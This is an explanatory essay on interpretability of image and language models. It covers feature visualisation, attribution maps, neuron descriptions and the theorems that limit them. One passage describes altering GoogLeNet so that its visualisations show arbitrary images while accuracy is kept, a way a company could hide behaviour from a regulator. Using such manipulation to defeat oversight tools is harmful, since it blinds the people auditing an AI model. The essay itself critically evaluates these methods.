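Here φₖ is a wave pattern, cₖ is the number that the search adjusts, and sₖ is a fixed scale. Researchers usually set sₖ to the typical strength of that wave in photographs, which is roughly proportional to its wavelength. Each step changes the picture along φₖ by an amount proportional to sₖ², because the computer multiplies by sₖ once when it calculates the gradient for cₖ and again when it turns cₖ back into pixels. A wave ten times finer therefore grows about a hundred times more slowly for the same slope. The scaling changes which peak the search is likely to reach, although it doesn't rule out any picture or move the peaks.

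The strongest restriction is a learned image prior. A second network G, trained to produce realistic pictures, turns a short list of numbers z into a picture, and the search adjusts z to maximise a(G(z)). The result can look very good. But if every cat in G's training data has whiskers, the picture for a unit that responds only to pointed ears will still show a whole cat with whiskers. According to *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), the main drawback of learned priors is that nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

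The problem is milder with the other restrictions but doesn't go away. They remove fine patterns that a photograph wouldn't contain at that strength, and some of those patterns matter, because Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks use faint patterns to classify ordinary photographs correctly. A search that suppresses fine detail will tend to omit such patterns even when the unit relies on them, and will show whatever visible shapes also excite the unit. The image is then easier to name, but it shows less of what the unit responds to.

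### Matching photographs instead of climbing

Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, matches activations to those of reference photographs instead of maximising the activation. It changes a noise picture until the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as they do for the references. For a class score, the references are random photographs of the class, and for a unit in the middle of the network, they are the photograph patches that excite it most.

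The method compares distributions by sorting both lists of activations and averaging the squared differences rank by rank. Suppose a filter that responds to eyes has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions in a reference photograph. A typical activation-maximisation picture repeats the eye everywhere and produces activations of 4, 5, 5 and 5. The average squared difference is (16 + 25 + 16 + 0) / 4 = 14.25, which pushes the search strongly towards removing most of the eyes. For units in the middle of the network, the method also multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the chosen unit. Otherwise, the picture for a unit that responds to birds' beaks might be full of grass, because birds often stand on it.

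Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier. They checked whether ResNet50 put each picture in the intended class, and whether CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures and captions, also identified that class.

| Pictures for ImageNet classes | ResNet50 gives the intended class | CLIP names the class |
|---|---|---|
| Wave-based search, as in *Feature Visualization* | 21.3% | 6.7% |
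| MACO (fixes the strengths of the waves and adjusts only their positions) | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion (matches summary statistics and maximises the class score) | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1% |

The low figures in the first column are odd, because the first two methods maximise the score of the class that ResNet50 then fails to predict. Görgün and colleagues think irrelevant features in the pictures raise the scores of other classes.

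VITAL's pictures are easier to recognise than those from the other methods. In a study with 58 participants, people describing pictures without hints came much closer to the right class name with VITAL. But recognition is a poor test of what the network has learned, particularly for class scores. The basic version of VITAL doesn't use the class score. It takes photographs that people have labelled "cat" and produces a picture with similar activations in earlier layers. If somebody scrambled the last layer so that the "cat" score responded to candles, the picture would still show a cat. The version with contribution estimates, which Görgün and colleagues use for other units, is less prone to this problem.

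### Photographs explain units better

Instead of generating pictures, anyone with a data set can look at the photographs that excite a unit most. Olah and colleagues argue that these photographs don't separate what a unit responds to from what merely appears next to it. For instance, the top photographs for one unit show clouds, while its generated pictures suggest that it responds to fluffiness in general. If Olah and colleagues are right, people should predict a unit's behaviour better from generated pictures than from photographs.

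Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). Participants saw reference pictures that excited a filter of GoogLeNet very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. Guessing would give 50%. Participants were right 82% of the time with pictures generated by the method in *Feature Visualization*, and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which had been included only as a baseline. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. With only one reference picture, they were right 65% of the time for generated pictures and 73% for photographs. The advantage of photographs was no smaller for experts than for other participants.

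The new pictures were also photographs, which gave photographic references a natural advantage. This is a fair reason for caution in drawing conclusions from the result about units in the abstract, but it is a weak defence of the generated pictures, because the purpose of explaining an image classifier is to predict what it does with photographs.

The test also doesn't separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. A participant who thinks the cloud unit responds to sky will still pick the right photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore designed a second experiment, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to say which square changed the unit's activation more. Generated pictures should help participants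 choose correctly if they isolate what causes the activation.

Generated pictures helped about as much as photographs did. People without reference pictures were right 60% of the time, compared with 68% for those who had seen generated pictures and 66% to 67% for those who had seen alternatives such as photographs. The improvement from generated pictures was (0.68 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or a fifth, of the possible improvement, by the formula Mayne and colleagues use for explanations in words.

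VITAL's pictures might do better, but its study mostly measured how well a picture matched a word or a set of photographs, and compared VITAL with other ways of generating pictures. The most important comparison is still with plain photographs as an explanation, and existing evidence gives little reason to prefer a generated picture when good photographs are available.

### Pictures that have nothing to do with the network's behaviour

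The networks in these experiments had not been altered to produce misleading visualisations. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether a feature visualisation could be completely wrong. They altered GoogLeNet so that the visualisations of its class scores showed any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The altered network still classified photographs almost as well as before, with its accuracy on ImageNet falling from 69.146% to 68.744%. In another network, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

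The alterations work because generated pictures are easy to tell apart from photographs, so a network can treat the two differently. Slack and colleagues had exploited the same weakness in LIME and SHAP. A company could alter its network this way to hide something from a regulator, although Geirhos and colleagues say this may rarely be plausible. They intended the alterations mainly as a proof of concept, and then asked whether a network that nobody has tampered with also treats generated pictures differently.

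For each layer of unaltered GoogLeNet, they compared the activations for two inputs by rank correlation, which is high when the same units are among the most active for both. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and photographs paired with the generated picture for their class. Then they rescaled the last figure:

score = (r(visualisation) − r(different)) / (r(same) − r(different))

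Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5, a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane have 0.3, and a cat photograph and the "cat" visualisation have 0.32. The score is (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1, so in that layer the visualisation resembles a cat photograph barely more than an aeroplane does.

The real scores were close to zero throughout the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. A picture generated to maximise the "cat" score therefore reaches that score through different intermediate computations than a photo of a cat does.

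Part of this is harmless, because early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and a generated picture can have strange colours and still show the right object. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for the early layers, but many middle layers respond to parts of objects, and a generated picture of a cat should activate those layers much as photographs of cats do. Agreement in the last layers is weak evidence, since the search forces the final score to be high whatever happens in earlier layers. The result covers one network and one way of making pictures. The same measurement would be useful for VITAL, but a good score would also be weak evidence, because VITAL adjusts its pictures to produce photograph-like activations.

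### A peak says little about the slopes

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method, even one with a better search, can guarantee a fix for this problem if it provides only the inputs with the highest and lowest activation.

Imagine a unit with a single input x between 0 and 1. Compare two functions it might compute:

f(x) = x¹⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

The functions f and g both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a perfect visualisation would be the same for both. But at x = 0.5, f gives 0.001 and g gives 0.999. If x measures how much an input looks like a cat, a unit that computes f responds only to nearly perfect cats, while one that computes g responds to anything faintly cat-like. Someone who has seen only the perfect cat can't tell which unit it came from.

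A cautious reader could always predict the value halfway between the lowest and the highest, and would never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that, without more knowledge, no cleverer rule is guaranteed to do better. Write Φ(f) for everything the visualisation provides, namely the two extreme inputs and their activations. For every rule D that turns Φ into a prediction, and every function f of the kind in question, there is another function f′ of the same kind with

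Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and max |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (highest − lowest) / 2

This holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained in the usual way, and even for functions that can only increase, like f and g. A second theorem covers an easier question, whether a new input's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range, and shows that no rule can answer it with certainty either.

More surprisingly, visualisation also fails for a plain weighted sum with more than one input. Take 0.99a + 0.01b and 0.01a + 0.99b, with a and b between 0 and 1. Both sums are highest when a and b are 1 and lowest when they are 0, but when a = 1 and b = 0, the first is 0.99 and the second is 0.01. As in the example at the beginning of the section, the picture shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

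One assumption that Geirhos and colleagues examined is a known limit on how steeply a unit's activation can change. Given such a limit, inputs close enough to the one that excites the unit most must also produce high activations. This helps only if the limit is small. A classifier that changes its answer when every pixel moves by one brightness step has activations that change steeply near almost every photograph, so the sensitivity that makes networks easy to fool also rules out this guarantee.

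The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't imply that visualisations are usually misleading. The functions f and g are opposite extremes, and a trained unit may well lie between them. People can also draw on their knowledge of what units in such networks tend to be like, which is presumably how Borowski's participants reached 82% with generated pictures alone. Photographs that excite a unit strongly have a similar weakness, since they show only where the activation is high, but they show this for inputs the network will receive.

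Geirhos and colleagues likewise don't deny that visualisations are useful for studying a network's units. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always looking at photographs as well. Even this isn't completely safe, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate which photographs excite a unit most.

### Describing units in words

Activation maximisation doesn't transfer easily to language models. Pixels can be made slightly brighter or darker, but words can't be changed gradually, and searches that swap them one by one tend to end in gibberish. Researchers therefore mostly rely on the equivalent of Borowski's photographs. They run a model on a large collection of text, gather the passages in which a unit is most active, and have another language model describe what the passages have in common. These descriptions are almost bound to sound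 plausible, so a better test is whether they predict the unit's activity on other text.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model. Their software agents run experiments on a unit before describing it. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that excite the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched units off, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then filled in activations that a model had guessed from the description. Where units are highly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

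The second test is more demanding. Random text is an easy contrast because most of it is unrelated to any particular unit. For example, one unit in the paper responds to Colorado and has a rare second role involving tornadoes. In a comparison with random passages, a description that mentioned only Colorado would score almost as well as a complete one.

Tigges and colleagues have also revived activation maximisation in a new form. A language model used the descriptions to write passages that excited units more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. The language model keeps these passages readable, which is the role of the learned image prior, so here too some of their content may come from the language model's tendencies rather than from the unit.

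A description of when a unit is active can also miss what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a unit in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model more likely to write "John", both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The machine-written description of the unit doesn't mention the name. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they therefore choose units by their effect on the output as well as by passages and descriptions. Units chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

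### The unit for cats and cars

All these methods assume that a unit has something like a meaning. The best-known evidence against this is unit 55, which responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several things with no apparent connection. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues considered whether the unit responds to some feature that cats and cars share. They decided that it doesn't, because feature visualisation showed the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars.

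*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studied superposition, which became the leading explanation. Much of the work on sparse autoencoders follows from this idea.

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped establish this, changed his mind. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread the early examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that unit 55 responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

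It is hard to choose between the two readings using generated pictures. The older reading relied on pictures that Geirhos and colleagues have since given good reasons to distrust, and anyone looking for a V shape can find one in many pictures. It would be more informative to show the network V shapes without fur, eyes or metal, and cat faces and cars with the V removed. If the plain shapes excite the unit and the altered cats don't, Cammarata is right about it.

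The rest of the essay, which he presents as a working hypothesis, is about networks in general. He says that flaws in GoogLeNet's design overloaded its later layers. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that later designs have adopted, 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer he studied became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If lack of space forced unrelated features into the same unit, the smallest versions should have had the most mixed units. Instead, their units covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one unit for all cars, while a large one had separate units for particular kinds.

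Cammarata's work is a good test of the superposition hypothesis for image classifiers, and its result is hard to reconcile with that hypothesis. However, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave independent participants a prediction test like Borowski's on nine image networks, most of them newer than GoogLeNet. None was easier for people to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the latest designs seemed to be harder. The two results may be compatible, since Cammarata's clearest figures concern one late layer of a model he retrained. But they conflict with any simple claim that newer designs have made units easier to interpret, and running the participants' test on his retrained networks would help resolve the question.

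For language models, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the units in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if the positive and negative sides of a unit's activation are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. His 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of units interpretable in an older model. He explains many of the apparent mixtures of meanings as the result of a unit's role expanding during training. One unit first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished unit would think it had two unrelated meanings.

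Cammarata admits that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the reader considers. This matters because almost any two topics can be connected, given enough freedom in choosing the connection, and the history of a unit can make a mixture understandable without making it easier to predict. But some mixtures disappear on closer inspection. For example, a unit for the Titanic also seemed to respond to unrelated text, until he noticed that the next word in that text was often "boat".

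The critics mostly object to the conclusion rather than to particular units. The summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting quotes or paraphrases several of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks the underlying problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers can so far account for less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of units matter.

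Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because labelling 90% of a network's units would still leave most of how they work together to produce an answer unexplained.

### What later measurements add

Some of the essay's case for language models was not new. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had reported that ordinary units describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Anthropic researchers still took the opposite view in August. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from the premise that each unit contributes to several features and its contribution depends on the context.

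How polysemantic a unit looks depends partly on whether one judges it by its inputs or its effects. The unit that promotes "John" responds to unrelated inputs but has a single effect. Shone and Dunlap looked at effects, and found that units contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A unit could still contribute one concept in one passage and a different one in another. Tigges and colleagues found that most units have either one role or one that matters far more than the others, but say some are genuinely polysemantic.

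*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that superposition exists in only part of a language model. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers. Linsefors expects features to overlap in that list, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the units of the MLP blocks, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, the units could be readable even though features overlap in the shared list, and Cammarata's critics and supporters would each be right about part of the model.

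The number of units involved is a separate obstacle. Tigges and colleagues kept the most active 7.8% of the units in the parts of the model they studied and set the rest to zero at every token. The model's average error on text (its loss) rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units each of 23 open models had to keep to hold the loss to the same rise. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many units, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per description, reading the larger set would take more than three days for a single token. A complete account would have to cover all of these units even if each had a clear meaning, though explaining one particular behaviour may take far fewer.

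The 2.9% is also an average over ordinary text. Attacks on image classifiers work by adding up many individually negligible effects. If language models are vulnerable in the same way, an attacker could use the weak activations that this test discards, and descriptions based on the strong ones would not reveal the attack.

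## Highlighting: scoring the parts of an input

Feature visualisation describes a unit in general, so researchers use attribution maps to find out why a network classified a particular photograph as a tiger cat. LIME and SHAP can produce these maps from the network's outputs alone, but they need many altered copies of the photograph. Most other methods use the gradient, which takes a single backward pass through the network to compute.

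### Sensitivity and contribution

The simplest map is the gradient itself. Simonyan and colleagues take the gradient of a class score S with respect to the pixel values, drop the signs, and keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel:

M(p) = max |∂S/∂x|, over the three colour values x of pixel p

A high M means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. The map is closely related to Goodfellow and colleagues' fast attack, but it keeps the sizes of a gradient's entries instead of their signs.

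Sensitivity is different from contribution. If S is a weighted sum, the map shows the sizes of the weights and is the same for every picture. A black pixel, whose value is zero, adds nothing to the sum but can still have the highest score on the map. Multiplying each gradient by the input value corrects this:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Suppose a unit has inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, weights of 2 and −3, and a constant of 0.1. Multiplying each input by its weight gives scores of 1.0 and −0.6, which add up with the constant to the activation, 0.5. Each score is the input's contribution compared with an input of zero. This works for a weighted sum, but a deep network's output may not change linearly between zero and the input.

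### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show what can go wrong with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose the output is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, and stays there as x increases. This flattening is called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The same could happen with a photograph. If the "cat" score stops rising once the network has detected one ear, then in a photograph with two ears a slight change to either has no effect on the score, and a gradient map leaves both dark.

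Their method, integrated gradients, follows the output all the way up. It starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information (usually a black picture), moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

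The scores always add up to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. As α grows, the output changes at a rate of

Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Adding up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the whole change in output. Each term of the sum belongs to one input value, and that term's total over the path is the value's score. In practice, averaging 20 to 300 gradients usually brings the total within 5% of the correct figure.

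Completeness ties the scores to the baseline. For the same network at x = 2:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 or 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

With several inputs, the choice of baseline can change the scores even if the output at the baseline stays the same. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two values, at the input (1, 3). From a baseline of (0, 0), the first value is smaller all along the path, so it gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. From a baseline of (2, 0), where the output is also 0, the second value is smaller for the first half of the path and the first value is smaller for the rest, so the first gets −0.5 and the second gets 1.5. The scores still add up to 1, but the first value, which had all the credit before, now has a negative score.

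A black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. The pixels of a black cat therefore score zero even if the network relies on them, and LIME has the same problem when it blacks out patches.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the class score is close to zero, but they warn that a low score isn't enough. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a microscope could bring its "elephant" score to zero. If the altered photograph were the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the map could contain traces of the microscope and of the change.

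### Grad-CAM

Pixel maps tend to be speckled. Grad-CAM avoids this by scoring positions in a late layer of filters, where activations are more likely to stand for parts of objects. Selvaraju and colleagues first give each filter k a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score S with respect to the filter's activations Aₖ at all Z positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over positions (i, j)

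They then add up the weighted activations at each position and apply a ReLU:

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)), summed over filters k

Suppose a filter for fur has a weight of 0.5 and a filter for wheels has a weight of −0.2. If their activations at a position are 4 and 0, the position's score is 2. If they are 0 and 3, the weighted sum is −0.6, which the ReLU turns into zero. A high score therefore marks a place where filters that favour the class are active, and the map leaves out evidence against the class.

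In VGG, a widely used image classifier, the map has only 14 by 14 positions. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each position covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so the map can show where a cat is but not where its whiskers are. The averaging also loses information. If activity in one filter raises the score on the left of the picture and lowers it equally on the right, that filter gets a weight of zero and contributes nothing to the map.

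### Relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity to divide up. They hand the whole output back to the units in the last hidden layer, then to the layer before, until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same at every layer. A unit k with relevance Rₖ passes this share to unit i in the layer below:

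R(i←k) = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k. If k has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to its sum, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −1. Positive relevance at a pixel means evidence for the class, and negative relevance means evidence against it.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9 and a relevance of 1, the shares are 30 and −29. A common fix is to add a number ε to the size of the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020) uses ε = 1 in the last layers of networks that classify microscope images of tissue. With ε = 1, the shares above shrink to about 2.7 and −2.6, but they add up to about 0.09 instead of 1.

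Sarpong and Commey note that in a ReLU network without constants, this version of relevance propagation gives the same scores as gradient times input. With constants, the scores can depend on how somebody wrote the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that have the same output for every input:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1), both networks output 1. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) assigns the two inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. The basic rule above gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but 2 and −1 for g.

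*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists independence from such details among the standard requirements for attribution. The requirement makes sense for studying how the output depends on the input, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its answer, since f and g compute it differently.

### Randomising the weights

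A map of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers in stages, from the last layer back to the first. After each stage, they compared the new map with the original. Their largest network, trained on ImageNet, took 17 stages.

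Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly did, even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which produces crisp outlines. Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed that its maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical. They multiplied its maps by Grad-CAM maps to get the sharper map that highlights the cat's stripes, and this combination also failed the test.

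In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new pictures. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

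With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the scores changed, and their rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so even random gradients produce something shaped like the picture.

Two of the inventors of integrated gradients had objected to an earlier paper by the same group. In *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), they point out that nearly 80% of a typical MNIST picture is black. With a black baseline, those pixels score zero for any network, so two maps automatically agree on most pixels. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the unsigned scores fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4, the value that multiplying the picture by random numbers would produce. When they kept the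 signs, it fell to zero.

This defends the numbers well but the maps less well. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people look at the maps rather than the numbers, and that careless colouring can hide the difference.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2021) object to the choice of pictures. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map and a map of a random network may both highlight it. They built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each picture showed two ImageNet objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, as its maps highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random network.

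Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the weights in some tasks. But Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute that its maps of ordinary pictures barely change when the weights are randomised, and people usually want explanations for ordinary pictures. A crisp outline of a bird is poor evidence about a network if a random network would produce the same outline.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, include several inventors of relevance propagation, which also does poorly on this test. They raise two problems:

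- **Noise scores well.** The test rewards maps for being unlike each other, and two maps of pure noise are about as unlike as maps can be. They proved this for a standard measure of similarity between pictures. Gradient maps may owe part of their good result to being noisy.
- **Randomising the last layers leaves the early ones intact.** If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, trained or random. A faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases.

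They also covered highlighted regions with a blurred copy of the picture and recorded how the output changed. In this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This nearly reverses the earlier ranking.

The randomisation test is still useful for catching maps that don't depend on the network's weights, but it can't show that a map is right. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes further than the test supports when it takes low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation as a sign that they highlight the parts of the input the model uses.

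### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Deletion tests directly check a map's ranking of pixels by importance. A researcher removes the highest-scoring pixels and runs the network again. A large drop in the class score counts in the map's favour.

Testing a highlighting by deleting the highlighted parts has the same flaw as LIME's filled-in pictures. The altered picture is out-of-distribution, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that this alone may lower the score. Suppose deleting the highlighted tenth of a photograph lowers the "cat" probability from 0.9 to 0.3. If deleting a random tenth in pieces of the same shape lowers it to 0.4, most of the drop comes from the holes. Comparing with random deletions helps, but holes over a cat's face may confuse the network in ways that holes over the grass do not.

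One response is Hooker and colleagues' "remove and retrain" test, described in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). The test deletes the highest-scoring pixels from all the training pictures and trains a new classifier on the result. Because the new classifier was trained on pictures with holes, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

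But the maps explain the original classifier, not the new one. A network might recognise cats only by a faint texture, although their ears would work equally well. A perfect map would highlight the texture. A new classifier trained on images without the texture would learn to use the ears, so its accuracy would stay high and the map would fail the test.

Other tests compare the map with a box that a person drew around the object. Selvaraju and colleagues turned maps into boxes on ImageNet and got the object or its location wrong for 56.5% of pictures with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with the plain gradient. The network labelled 30.4% of the pictures wrongly, so many of these errors came from its labels rather than the maps. Agreement with such boxes also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because if a network identifies a butterfly partly by the leaf under it, a faithful map should include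 the leaf.

### How much the methods disagree

Different attribution methods can produce very different maps of the same answer. Sarpong and Commey cite a 2022 study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, since the methods measure different things. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is correctly 0, because a small change in x does not affect the output, and integrated gradients correctly gives x a score of 1, because the output has risen by 1 since x = 0. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

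Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between maps to choices that readers rarely see, such as the baseline and the path from it. Reporting these choices would help a reader tell why two maps differ, but it wouldn't show which one to use.

Retraining the network is another source of disagreement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" seems to mean that the ranking orders every pair of features. The proof assistant Lean has checked the four-line core proof.

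If pointed ears and a faint texture always occur together, one training run may produce a network that relies more on the ears, and another an equally accurate network that relies more on the texture. A single importance ranking for both networks must be wrong about one of them, unless it ranks the two features as tied. A user who wants explanations that stay the same across training runs may therefore have to accept ties.

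### An impossibility theorem

People often read a positive score as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither reading is safe for a large group of methods. The theorem covers every method whose scores Φ have two properties:

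- **Completeness:** Σ Φⱼ = f(x) − (average output over the baseline)
- **Linearity:** if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the score of feature j is the score it would get from fⱼ alone

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Grad-CAM doesn't, because its scores don't add up to a change in output.

A small example shows the difficulty. Take three networks with one input, all with an output of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2:

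| Network | Integrated gradients at x = 2, from 0 | Gradient at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | −1 |

This example shows a weakness of integrated gradients as well as the gradient. Near x = 2, the first output is rising, the second is flat and the third is falling, but completeness requires the same score for all three. You therefore can't tell from the score what a small increase in x would do.

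For the general theorem, pick two ways the output might depend on feature j within a distance δ of x, such as rising (g₀) and falling (g₁). Somebody sees only the scores and has to say which is true. Let p₀ be the chance of a correct answer for the least favourable network that behaves like g₀, and p₁ the same for g₁. Then, whatever rule the person follows,

p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" achieves 1 + 0. No way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better. (Bilodeau and colleagues write this as specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.)

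The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the small neighbourhood of x, as a black picture or a set of training data normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near x with simple linear pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. One can then fix the behaviour near x and change the function further away until the score reaches any desired value.

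The plain gradient avoids this problem, because we can always use it to tell whether a feature matters for small enough changes to the input. But those changes may have to be smaller than one brightness step.

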